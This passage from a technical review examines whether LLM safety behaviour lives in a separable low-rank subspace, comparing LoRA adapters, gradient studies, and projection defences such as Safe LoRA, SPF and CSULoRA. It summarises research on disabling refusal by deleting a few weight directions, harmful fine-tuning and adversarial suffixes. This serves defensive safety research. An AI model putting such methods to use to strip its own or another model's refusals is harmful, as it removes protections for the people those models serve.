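In other experiments, A changed considerably during training. Hu and colleagues trained two rank-64 adapters on GPT-3 from different random starts and found that the adapters shared some of their strongest input directions, while two random matrices did not. In the reasoning experiments of *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), the median adapter's A grew to 5.7 times its initial norm, so most of the final A came from training.

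The learning rate is one likely reason for the difference. Mou and colleagues trained their adapters at 1e-5, while Shuttleworth and colleagues note that the tutorials for the most popular LoRA software use 1e-3 or more, so A may have moved relatively little in the safety adapters. Comparing the overlap score for A0 with the score after training would test this directly.

Random input directions could also explain why a larger update had a smaller effect on ordinary prompts. Eight random directions out of 4,096 typically capture only about 4% of an activation's length, while an update built from the activations themselves would capture far more. Random directions don't explain why LoRA moved the hidden states more on jailbreaks. For that to happen, B must have learned to respond to some difference between harmful and ordinary prompts that remains in the few numbers A extracts.

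### Two further overlap results

Mou and colleagues also varied the adapter's rank and the number of directions they kept when measuring overlap. The overlap was close to zero when they kept no more directions than the adapter's rank, and rose substantially when they kept more. They also found that the number of non-negligible singular values of ΔW equalled the adapter's rank (20 at rank 20 and 4 at rank 4). They take this as evidence that safety occupies a subspace of that size. But LoRA's formula caps the number at the adapter's rank, so the count mostly reflects the rank the developer chose.

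The jump in overlap is harder to explain. The extra directions have singular values of about zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the adapter's update and should be unrelated to W0. Their high score suggests an artefact. For example, if the researchers calculated ΔW by subtracting weights stored at 16-bit precision, the result would include rounding errors, which are larger where the weights are larger, so their pattern could resemble W0. The same artefact could raise the scores for full fine-tuning, where many of the changes are tiny. Repeating the measurement at higher precision would show whether rounding affects the scores.

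The comparison with other adapters is better evidence that safety is unusual. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mou and colleagues trained one adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples. Both overlapped more with W0 than the safety adapter did, and both reduced general ability more. If all three adapters had kept their random starting directions, they would have overlapped with W0 about equally, so the difference must come from training.

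The researchers conclude that finance and code are more entangled with the model's existing knowledge, but the length and variety of the answers could also explain the difference. Refusals are short and similar, so the loss on them can fall quickly, leaving small gradients that hardly change A. Finance and programming answers are longer and more varied, and would keep moving A towards the strong directions of the activations. Comparing the adapters at equal update sizes would help separate these explanations, as would training an adapter on short, repetitive answers unrelated to safety.

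### Whether low overlap protects ability

Some of Mou and colleagues' own training runs suggest that overlap matters little. The table compares two Qwen2.5-7B models they trained with DPO, one with full fine-tuning on mixed data and one with LoRA on safety data alone.

| Measure | Full DPO, mixed data | LoRA DPO, safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | 29.95 | 29.40 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.66 | 7.71 |
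| MMLU (%) | 70.50 | 70.20 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| HumanEval (%) | 82.56 | 81.52 |

The two models are about equally capable and, on this test, about equally safe. The only sizeable difference, 12 questions on MATH-500, could be due to chance. If full DPO shares the high overlap that the researchers describe for full fine-tuning in general, overlap had little effect on capability here. The general-purpose data and DPO's small updates would be enough to explain the good scores.

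In the experiment with different ranks, the overlap measured on the directions the adapter used was close to zero at every rank. Overlap therefore can't explain why very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more than higher ranks did.

Low overlap isn't specific to safety either. Hu and colleagues also found it in a GPT-3 adapter. They measured the norm of UᵀWV, where U and V hold the adapter's output and input directions and W is the original matrix. This norm measures how strongly the original matrix already connects the adapter's input directions to its output directions. It was 0.32 at rank 4, about 16 times the chance level, and about six times chance at rank 64.

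They also compared the norm of the update, 6.91, with the value of 0.32, and concluded that the adapter amplifies, by a factor of about 21, features that the model had learned but barely used. On this account, an adapter strengthens existing features instead of filling a part of the weights that the model left empty. The same could be true of refusal, since instruction-tuned models already refuse many harmful requests before further safety training. The overlap score of Mou and colleagues couldn't detect such amplification, because the score includes only the eight strongest directions of W0.

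*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a similar separation in activations. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, were trained on the changes that adapters make to a model's activations. The adapters' features occupied a different subspace from the base model's. The paper presents this as a potential safety problem, because auditors using tools built for the base model may miss what an adapter has added.

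### New directions and forgetting

Near-orthogonality can even accompany forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of models' weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, looking for "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the new matrix that have a low cosine with every singular direction of the old one. A new direction can have a low cosine with every old one because it can be a mixture of thousands of them.

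They examined RoBERTa models trained on classification, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and LLaMA 2 models of the same size trained on mathematics or code. Models trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. The researchers give a simple example of how intruder dimensions arise. If v is a random direction and λ is larger than the largest singular value of the original weight matrix W, then W + λvvᵀ has a new leading direction close to v, which is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. LoRA's update is similar because it is concentrated in a few directions.

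In RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, which the researchers measured as the loss on text like that used in the original training. In the LLaMA 2 models, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues found the strongest one in each matrix and shrank it after training. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by only 0.1%. In a rank-16 adapter, the same change removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Shrinking them to 70% instead removed 28.2% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 2.7%.

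As a comparison, they shrank original directions of similar strength, which made forgetting worse. This isn't a strong control, because it removes part of the original model, whereas shrinking an intruder mostly undoes part of the fine-tuning. Almost any method of shrinking an update should restore some of the lost ability. Shrinking the whole adapter by an equal amount would better test whether the intruders do more damage than the rest of it. The experiment does show that a large part of some LoRA updates causes forgetting but contributes little to the task.

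These results don't directly contradict Mou and colleagues. The search for intruder dimensions compares the output directions of the new weight matrix with all the old ones, while the safety measurements compare the input directions of the update with eight old ones. The tasks in the intruder-dimension study also didn't include refusal training. But the results make it hard to treat a low cosine with the old directions as protection in itself.

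They also suggest that the training settings matter more than using LoRA. The LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both learned the new task equally well. At high learning rates, they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Keeping α at 8 for every rank, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. Mou and colleagues used a low learning rate and, for their rank-8 adapters, an α of twice the rank, so their adapters may have had few intruder dimensions. The same adapter trained at a much higher learning rate might cause the model to lose more ability.

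Shuttleworth and colleagues used LoRA to train RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated with each task, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning. The lowest-rank adapters performed worst. A developer who merges a new safety adapter after every round of testing could face the same problem, though refusal data from successive rounds are more alike than these six tasks.

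### The rank of safety gradients

Two studies from 2026 examined gradients instead of finished updates. All seven people who wrote one also worked on the other, and their figures for safety gradients are almost the same, so the studies count as one body of evidence. In the first, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated the gradients of the loss on refusals, mathematics problems and programming tasks for three instruction-tuned models. They split each gradient into singular directions and measured how much of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values) lay in the strongest ones.

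| Model | Directions kept | Safety (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 85 | 45 | 35 |
| | 100 | 96 | 77 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 88 | 48 | 32 |
| | 100 | 98 | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 90 | 32 | 40 |
| | 100 | 98 | 75 | 82 |

Ten directions captured most of the safety gradient but less than half of the other gradients. This is good evidence that a low-rank update is enough for refusal training, and it fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's view that refusal needs fewer dimensions than reasoning.

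Safety gradients may have lower rank partly because refusals are short and similar to one another. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A brief refusal contributes fewer terms than a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and refusals that repeat the same phrases contribute similar terms. Showing that the low rank is due to safety itself would require a comparison with harmless answers of the same length and variety. Testing refusals that explain their reasons in different ways would also help.

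The other study, *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient from 256. Its overlap measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the sum of the squared entries of U1ᵀU2 divided by the number of directions in the smaller set, where U1 and U2 hold the leading output directions of the two gradients. For three general refusals, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.85 on Llama 2, 0.83 to 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.89 to 0.94 on the Mistral and Qwen models.

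The chance level depends on how many directions the researchers kept. If they kept 20 directions from each gradient in a 4,096-dimensional space, the chance level would be about 0.005, and an overlap of 0.8 would be far above chance. If they kept every direction of the average gradient, the overlap could be close to 1 automatically, because 256 examples contain enough tokens to span the whole space.

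### Restoring safety with one example

Zhang and colleagues' behavioural results make it more likely that the overlap is real. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful answers, which raised attack success from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it ten times on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal, and attack success fell to zero. The same treatment lowered attack success from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below each model's rate before the harmful training.

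Training on the single example barely reduced ability on the tests the researchers used. Llama-3.1-8B kept a score of 84.9% on GSM8K after they trained it on that task and then repaired it. The repair's effect on safety depended on the example. On a damaged Llama 2 model, a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4%, while two general refusals brought it to zero. Using more examples improved safety little further and noticeably reduced task performance.

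They also restored safety without ordinary training by adding the strongest directions of the safety gradient to the weights. Twenty directions were enough, so they describe the intrinsic dimension of safety as below 20. That figure is per weight matrix. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 attention and MLP matrices, so the whole change could involve 4,480 separate pairs of input and output directions.

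All of these models could already refuse before the harmful training. One example may have been enough because it reactivated a behaviour the model still had, which is easier than teaching a model to recognise new attacks. The tests of mathematics, knowledge and conversation barely measure over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when the only training example is a refusal.

### Conflict between safety and task gradients

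If safety and general ability were independent under the gradient condition, the cosine between their gradients would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tracked this cosine while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The safety gradient was strongly opposed to the gradient from harmful training data, as expected. Its cosine with the mathematics and code gradients fluctuated around zero but was usually negative.

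A negative cosine means that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. A step towards refusal would slightly raise the loss on mathematics, and a step towards mathematics would slightly weaken refusal. Even a small negative value would be unlikely to arise by chance, since two random directions among 8 billion weights would have a typical cosine of only about 0.00001 in magnitude.

The conflict may come from how the model begins its answer rather than from its mathematical ability. Refusal training makes the model more likely to begin with words such as "Sorry", and mathematics training makes it more likely to begin a solution. These two changes could oppose each other even if the model used separate weights for the mathematics itself. Recalculating the cosine with the first few tokens of each answer left out of the loss would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice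 between refusing and answering.

Zhang and colleagues used the measurements to design a training method called SPF. At each step, it calculates the safety gradient from one refusal. If the task gradient opposes the safety gradient, SPF removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient's leading output directions. Ordinary training on GSM8K raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 7.6%, while SPF lowered it to zero. Mathematics accuracy was almost the same, at 84.9% and 84.7% respectively. When the task was writing database queries, attack success was 28.5% after ordinary training and zero with SPF, and the task score fell from 98.3% to 98.0%.

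The model could therefore learn both tasks without the few directions that most affected refusal. This is stronger evidence for some kind of separation than a low overlap score, because the researchers changed the update and measured the result. But removing harmful components cannot explain all of the gain, since at best it should have kept the attack success rate where it was. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 23.6% before any fine-tuning to 1.8% after mathematics training with SPF. SPF leaves task gradients unchanged when they agree with the safety gradient, and those steps may have made the model safer.

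SPF addresses the reverse of the safety tax, and its method might not work against the tax itself. The gradients suggest that other abilities depend on many more directions than refusal does. If so, removing all of those directions from a safety update could leave too little of the update to teach the model to refuse.

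## Experiments that remove or transfer a safety subspace

If safety behaviour had its own subspace of the weights, removing that subspace would stop a model from refusing without affecting its other abilities, and copying it into a model that had lost its refusals would restore them. Researchers who built the subspace from a model's activations during refusals mostly report success at either removal or transfer. The most thorough test of subspaces built from differences between checkpoints found nothing specific to safety.

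### Deleting directions from the original weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models for weights that matter to refusal and little else. They collected the activations X that reach a weight matrix W while the model refuses harmful requests, and took the leading singular directions of the outputs WX. Each direction u defines a rank-1 component of W, uuᵀW, which they could delete. They repeated the procedure with ordinary instructions to find the components that matter for general use.

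Deleting from each matrix only the direction in which the layer responds most strongly during a refusal lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to 38%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer about four. The model evidently needs that direction for almost any text.

The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap. Let Πs be the projection onto the leading output directions for refusals, Πu the projection onto those for ordinary answers, and I the identity matrix. They deleted

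(I − Πu)ΠsW

which is the refusal part of the matrix without its component along the main ordinary directions. With six refusal directions and 96 ordinary ones, accuracy stayed at 58%. But the model now failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests, and 97% of those with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to break refusals. Across their settings, deleting fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in a matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to disable refusal at a modest cost in accuracy. A similar search over individual weights found a safety-critical set of about 3%.

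This is good evidence that some directions matter much more for refusal than for multiple-choice tests. The formula removes the main ordinary directions from any model, so the orthogonality is built into the method and isn't a finding. The tests are also lenient. Wei and colleagues treat accuracy above 50% as acceptable, but a fall from 58% to 50% removes about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. They also count any answer, even a useless one, as a successful attack if it lacks a standard refusal phrase.

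Deletion also does not show that refusal has to stay where Wei and colleagues found it. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest of the 7B model on instructions from the Alpaca dataset. After 50 examples, attack success was 85% with 67% of the weights frozen and 91% with none frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, lowering attack success from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

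### Projecting later updates onto the alignment difference

A developer who could isolate the safety directions could also use them to repair a model after someone else had fine-tuned it. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, tried this without any training or data. Many developers publish both a base model, which only continues text, and an aligned version that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. For each layer, Safe LoRA takes the difference

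V = Waligned − Wbase

and treats the space spanned by its columns as the safety subspace. If D is the update from later LoRA fine-tuning, its projection onto that subspace is

V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀD

Safe LoRA replaces D with this projection in layers where the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed the replacement in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

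Hsu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, which are square in Llama-2-7B. The difference between two separately trained square matrices normally has full rank, so its columns span the whole space and projecting with the exact formula leaves D unchanged. Yet when they used this formula after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model's harmfulness score was only 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Either V was close to rank-deficient or inverting VᵀV introduced numerical errors.

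The faster version replaces the projection with VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. It did slightly better, with a harmfulness score of 1.055 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34 instead of 5.96. Unlike a projection, this matrix multiplies the part of D along V's i-th output direction by σi²/‖V‖, where σi is the matching singular value. It therefore gives more weight to the strongest alignment directions and changes the overall size of the update, and a smaller harmful update does less harm whatever its direction.

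*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compared a similar projection with plain shrinkage to the same size. The projection restored more refusals than shrinkage after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but only matched it when attackers had trained the model to resist repair.

The more basic problem is that V contains more than refusal training. Between the base and aligned checkpoints, a developer also teaches the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and format its answers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that V includes the instruction tuning. They got almost the same results with a narrower difference, using the aligned model after harmful fine-tuning as the unaligned model. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same aligned-minus-unaligned projection to measure how far each layer's update departs from alignment, then prunes the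 layers most likely to damage safety.

### Transferring a low-rank safety component

Zhou and colleagues developed LSSF to extract a narrower component. They begin with a "safety vector", the change in weights that makes a model safer, which they obtain with little compute by training an aligned model on 500 harmful answers and reversing the sign of the update. Then they run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model and find each layer's leading output directions, much as Wei and colleagues did. They project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to a fine-tuned model.

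The method chooses how many directions to keep using pi = σi²/Σσj², the share of the outputs' energy along each direction. It adds up −pi log pi, starting with the strongest direction, and stops when the sum passes a chosen fraction of the total over all directions. The subspace is therefore larger in layers whose outputs spread over more directions. The method can also give the stronger directions extra weight.

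The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on three tasks. The refusal rates are for AdvBench, and BLEU measures how closely the answers match reference answers. RESTA is an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector.

| Repair | AG's News accuracy (%) | Refusals (%) | Yahoo Answers accuracy (%) | Refusals (%) | Medical BLEU | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
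| None | 86 | 4 | 63 | 4 | 0.44 | 11 |
| RESTA | 69 | 51 | 25 | 33 | 0.18 | 91 |
| LSSF | 85 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 0.42 | 99 |

After training on AG's News, Qwen2.5-7B refused 9% of AdvBench prompts. LSSF raised this to 100% without reducing accuracy. RESTA raised it to 99%, so the advantage of filtering the vector depends on the model.

A second experiment is more directly relevant to safety adapters. The adapter that Zhou and colleagues trained on jailbreaks had roughly halved Llama-3.1-8B's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. When they added only the part of the adapter's update that passed the filter to the original model, the scores were 68.20% and 82.42%, about the same as before safety training, and the model still refused 99% of AdvBench requests. Filtering the update from full fine-tuning worked equally well. Most of the damage to general ability therefore came from parts of the update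 that weren't needed for refusal.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the low-rank safety subspace is "isolated from the model's general capabilities". Their method doesn't establish this, because they keep the leading refusal directions without subtracting the ones that ordinary text also uses. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the first refusal direction made a model useless. Adding a small change along a shared direction can be harmless even if deleting the original weights along it is harmful. This would explain both results without the subspace being isolated.

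The experiment also needs a control for the size of the update. Projection makes an update smaller, so Zhou and colleagues would have to compare their component with the full update scaled down to the same length, and with a projection onto the same number of random directions. Their baseline for the adapter, DARE, drops a random share of the update's entries and scales up the rest. The BIG-Bench Hard score with DARE was 31.89%, almost as low as with the unfiltered adapter, so dropping entries at random did little to raise it. DARE doesn't test the effect of a smaller update, because scaling up the remaining entries restores the lost size.

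The component may not be very low in rank either. In tests of different thresholds without extra weighting, the refusal rate approached 100% only at thresholds above about 80% of the total entropy. Weak directions count for more in entropy than in energy, so an 80% threshold could include many of them. The tests also don't cover over-refusal.

### Testing useful and harmful training

To call a subspace specific to safety, researchers have to show that it affects harmful learning more than useful learning. For *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues designed four experiments around this comparison. They used base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They also safety-tuned the two Llama base models themselves by training them on the safe answers in BeaverTails.

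For each matrix, they took the difference between the aligned or safety-tuned weights and the base weights, and collected its k leading output directions as the columns of Uk. With D again standing for the update from later fine-tuning, they formed

Pk = UkUkᵀ, Dparallel = PkD, Dorthogonal = (I − Pk)D

The parallel version keeps only the part of the update inside the candidate safety subspace, and the orthogonal version removes that part. Each version was added back to the aligned or safety-tuned model, and the resulting model was tested. The controls used k random singular directions of the same difference matrix and k directions from a random matrix.

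#### Keeping the alignment directions

In the first experiment, each model was trained separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. Usefulness was measured by accuracy on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

The alignment directions contained no more of the energy of the useful or harmful update than random directions did, and the share kept rose in proportion to k for both updates. But the part of an update along the alignment directions had a stronger effect on behaviour. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53% on GSM8K with alignment directions and 50% with random ones, compared with 47% for the aligned model and 61% after the full update. After harmful training, the harmfulness scores were 1.80 with alignment directions and 1.65 with random ones, compared with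 1.55 for the aligned model and 2.09 after the full update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether the training is useful or harmful.

Safe LoRA treats the part of an update along alignment directions as the safe part. In these models, that part made harmful training more effective than the part along random directions did, which undermines the reasoning behind the method.

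The symmetry between useful and harmful learning is less clear in larger models. In Llama 2 7B, a quarter of the alignment directions preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, they preserved 40% of the gain, compared with 30%. The advantage over random directions is similarly larger for harmfulness in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. However, the differences in mathematics are about one percentage point on GSM8K, which is within the noise, so these results can't settle whether the directions matter equally for both kinds of learning. The directions may be partly specialised for harmful learning, a possibility the conclusion leaves out.

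#### Removing them from contaminated training

The second experiment is closer to what a fine-tuning provider might face. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data, trained each model on the mixture, and tried to filter out the harm. The table shows their Qwen2.5-3B results by the share of directions left in the update.

| Measure | Directions | Aligned model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | Full update |
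|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | Alignment | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| | Random matrix | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Harmfulness (1–5) | Alignment | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.99 |
| | Random matrix | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.99 |

Reducing the share from 99% to 25% lowered harmfulness from 1.83 to 1.58 and mathematics accuracy from 69% to 64%. With 75% of the directions left, the model kept 58% of the gain in mathematics and 56% of the increase in harmfulness. No setting both removed most of the added harmfulness and kept most of the gain in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues describe these figures as the effect of removing alignment directions, but they caption the table as a parallel projection, which would keep those directions. Under either reading, usefulness and harmfulness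 rise and fall together.

An update that keeps 99% of its directions, even random ones, should behave almost like the full update, but in the table it kept only about two-thirds of both effects. Other models show similar gaps. Something besides the choice of directions seems to have weakened the updates, perhaps rounding when the researchers added them to 16-bit weights. This would affect every type of projection, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them, but it makes the sizes of the effects less reliable.

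On the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, MMLU scores hardly changed across the projections, and the models refused only 3–6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the lower harmfulness. Projecting one layer at a time in the 1.5B model didn't separate harm from usefulness in any of the ten layers tested.

#### Comparing the updates and activations

The first two experiments tested one candidate subspace. In the third, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for any shared safety directions by comparing the leading output directions of the updates. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, using the formula Zhang and colleagues applied to gradients. They kept enough directions to capture a chosen share of each update's energy, so the sets could differ in size. The overlap expected by chance is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions.

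If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should change it in opposite directions, and mathematics training should change it little. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but in the aligned models the largest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training. In the safety-tuned models, the largest was between mathematics training and safety tuning, and it was much larger than the overlap between harmful training and safety tuning. The weight updates showed the same pattern in a Llama 3.2 1B model that the researchers made safer with DPO.

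A small safety subspace could have little effect on these overlap scores. If two updates each have 500 important directions and share ten that control refusal, those ten add only 0.02 to the score. Similarity in how the updates handle ordinary text could easily add more. Useful and harmful training also start from the same weights and use the same settings, which may make their updates similar for reasons unrelated to safety.

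The safety-tuned models are weak substitutes for a safety adapter because neither learned to refuse reliably. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official aligned version scored 1.74. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 4.13 to 3.41. The models' updates may therefore reflect learning to answer questions in general more than learning to refuse harmful ones.

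The fourth experiment applied the overlap formula to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets through the models and recorded the hidden state at the last generated token. Activations from the harmful and mathematics prompts shared more of their leading directions than chance would predict, and in some models more than activations from the two harmful sets shared with each other. They got the same result with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset in place of the mathematics prompts.

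A model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even when their activation subspaces overlap. Suppose harmless prompts had activations (x, y, 1) and harmful ones (x, y, −1), where x and y vary widely. Both sets would span all three dimensions and have an overlap of 1, but the sign of the third coordinate would separate them perfectly. The experiment is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in particular models, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else.

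### Why both sets of results can hold

The adapter studies compared safety updates with the original weights W0, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared an alignment or safety update with the updates from later training. Mou and colleagues found that a new safety update overlapped much less with W0 under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman made a similar comparison on reasoning models, for both input and output directions. They found slightly less overlap with LoRA for most weights, a result they call preliminary.

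The results needn't conflict, because a safety update can be orthogonal to the strongest direction of the original weights and still be entangled with later learning. For example, if the original weights are W0 = diag(10, 1, 0.1), the strongest direction is the first axis. A safety update that acts only on the second axis has no overlap with that direction, but it overlaps completely with later mathematics training that also acts on the second axis.

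The updates also differed. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning, for which Mou and colleagues also found substantial overlap. Ponkshe's group considered up to 99% of the output directions, while Mou's group looked at eight input directions. A direct test would repeat the four experiments with a LoRA adapter trained only on refusals, starting from a model that already follows instructions.

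Low overlap with W0 might help explain why adding an adapter barely reduces a model's abilities, although the measurements don't establish this. Even when adding the adapter does little harm, its entanglement with later updates makes it hard to fine-tune the model on a new task and then filter out the damage to its refusals with a simple projection.

Ponkshe and colleagues undermine the strongest form of the orthogonality claim, that safety occupies directions which other abilities don't use. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they provide good evidence against using the leading directions of an alignment difference to filter out harm. They also conclude that projection-based defences are unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness, which goes further than their experiments support. The directions with the most energy may not be the ones that control refusal. Wei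 and colleagues found more specific directions by using activations from refusals and removing the directions important to ordinary text. The relevant directions could also change during training, or a model could combine information across layers in a way that a separate projection for each matrix can't capture.

The SPF method of Zhang and colleagues is a counterexample to the broadest reading, because it kept models safe during mathematics training with almost no loss of accuracy. It recalculates the safety directions at every step, so a useful safety constraint doesn't require a permanent subspace used only for safety.

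### Later projection methods

Some developers of projection methods have responded to these problems by making their filters less strict. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) still use the aligned-minus-base difference, but they don't discard everything outside its subspace. They find the difference's main input and output directions, keeping enough to explain 95% of its energy. They then split a LoRA update into four parts, according to whether only its inputs, only its outputs, both or neither lie along those directions.

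The part that is aligned on both sides stays unchanged. If Eb is the energy of another part, Ealigned that of the fully aligned part and Etotal that of the whole update, CSULoRA multiplies the other part by

1/(1 + λb), where λb = Eb/(Ealigned + 0.05Etotal)

Suppose 10% of the energy lies in the fully aligned part and 90% lies outside the alignment directions on both sides. Then λb = 0.9/0.15 = 6, and the outside part shrinks to one-seventh of its size. If the shares were reversed, the outside part would keep about 90% of its size.

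Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe answers. The table compares several repairs, using IFEval to measure usefulness and AdvBench for attacks.

| Method | Llama IFEval (%) | Llama attack success (%) | Gemma IFEval (%) | Gemma attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
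| Ordinary LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19 | 63.57 | 6.54 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

CSULoRA removed nearly all the added harm and kept most of what the Llama model had learned about following instructions. On Gemma, it kept all the instruction-following gains. These results look much better than the proportional losses Ponkshe and colleagues found, but they don't show that the alignment directions are specific to safety. CSULoRA usually shrinks an update, and the researchers didn't compare it with uniform shrinkage. Shrinkage could plausibly have caused the repair, because unsafe examples made up only 5% of the training data and their effects may fade sooner than those of the other 95%. The part of the update that CSULoRA leaves unchanged also lies along the kind of directions that made harmful training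 more effective in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments.

The Safe LoRA baseline is sensitive to its settings. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the same threshold for both models, and it worked on Gemma but not on Llama. A lower threshold changed very few layers. The failure on Llama might therefore come from projecting too few layers rather than from the subspace. They also measured attack success by searching for refusal phrases, without checking whether the answers were harmful.

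The CSULoRA paper cites an earlier version of the study by Ponkshe and colleagues and accepts its main objection. It describes the estimated subspace as "only a proxy" that may include directions unrelated to safety, and presents CSULoRA as a practical correction that does not guarantee safe behaviour.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) attributes the failure of weight constraints to redundancy, since many different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. Its method therefore acts at the output layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. A harmful token is likely only if that activation has a large component along the token's direction, however the earlier layers produced it.

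*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the alignment difference with activations from harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, its method removes the part of each weight update that would change a layer's outputs on those prompts. This is the activation condition with the roles reversed, because it protects refusals from task training instead of protecting abilities from safety training. The method works even if the protected directions also serve other purposes. However, the model can't use those directions to learn the new task, which may limit learning severely if harmful and useful prompts share as many activation directions as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

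## Experiments on activations

Much of the evidence that refusal needs few dimensions comes from activations, not weights. A rank-1 weight update connects the two. If u and v are vectors of length 1 and c is a constant, the update ΔW = cuvᵀ changes a layer's output for an input x by

ΔWx = c(vᵀx)u

If adding a single direction u to the activations makes a model refuse, a rank-1 adapter could produce refusal by adding u whenever its input contains a second direction, v. An adapter with the right u but a poor v would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

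This applies most directly to the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection, whose outputs are added to the hidden state. The effect of an update to an up-projection passes through the rest of the MLP first, so it can change the hidden state in different directions for different inputs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters worked better on up-projections than on down-projections, so a fixed refusal direction probably doesn't fully explain their results.

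### The single refusal direction

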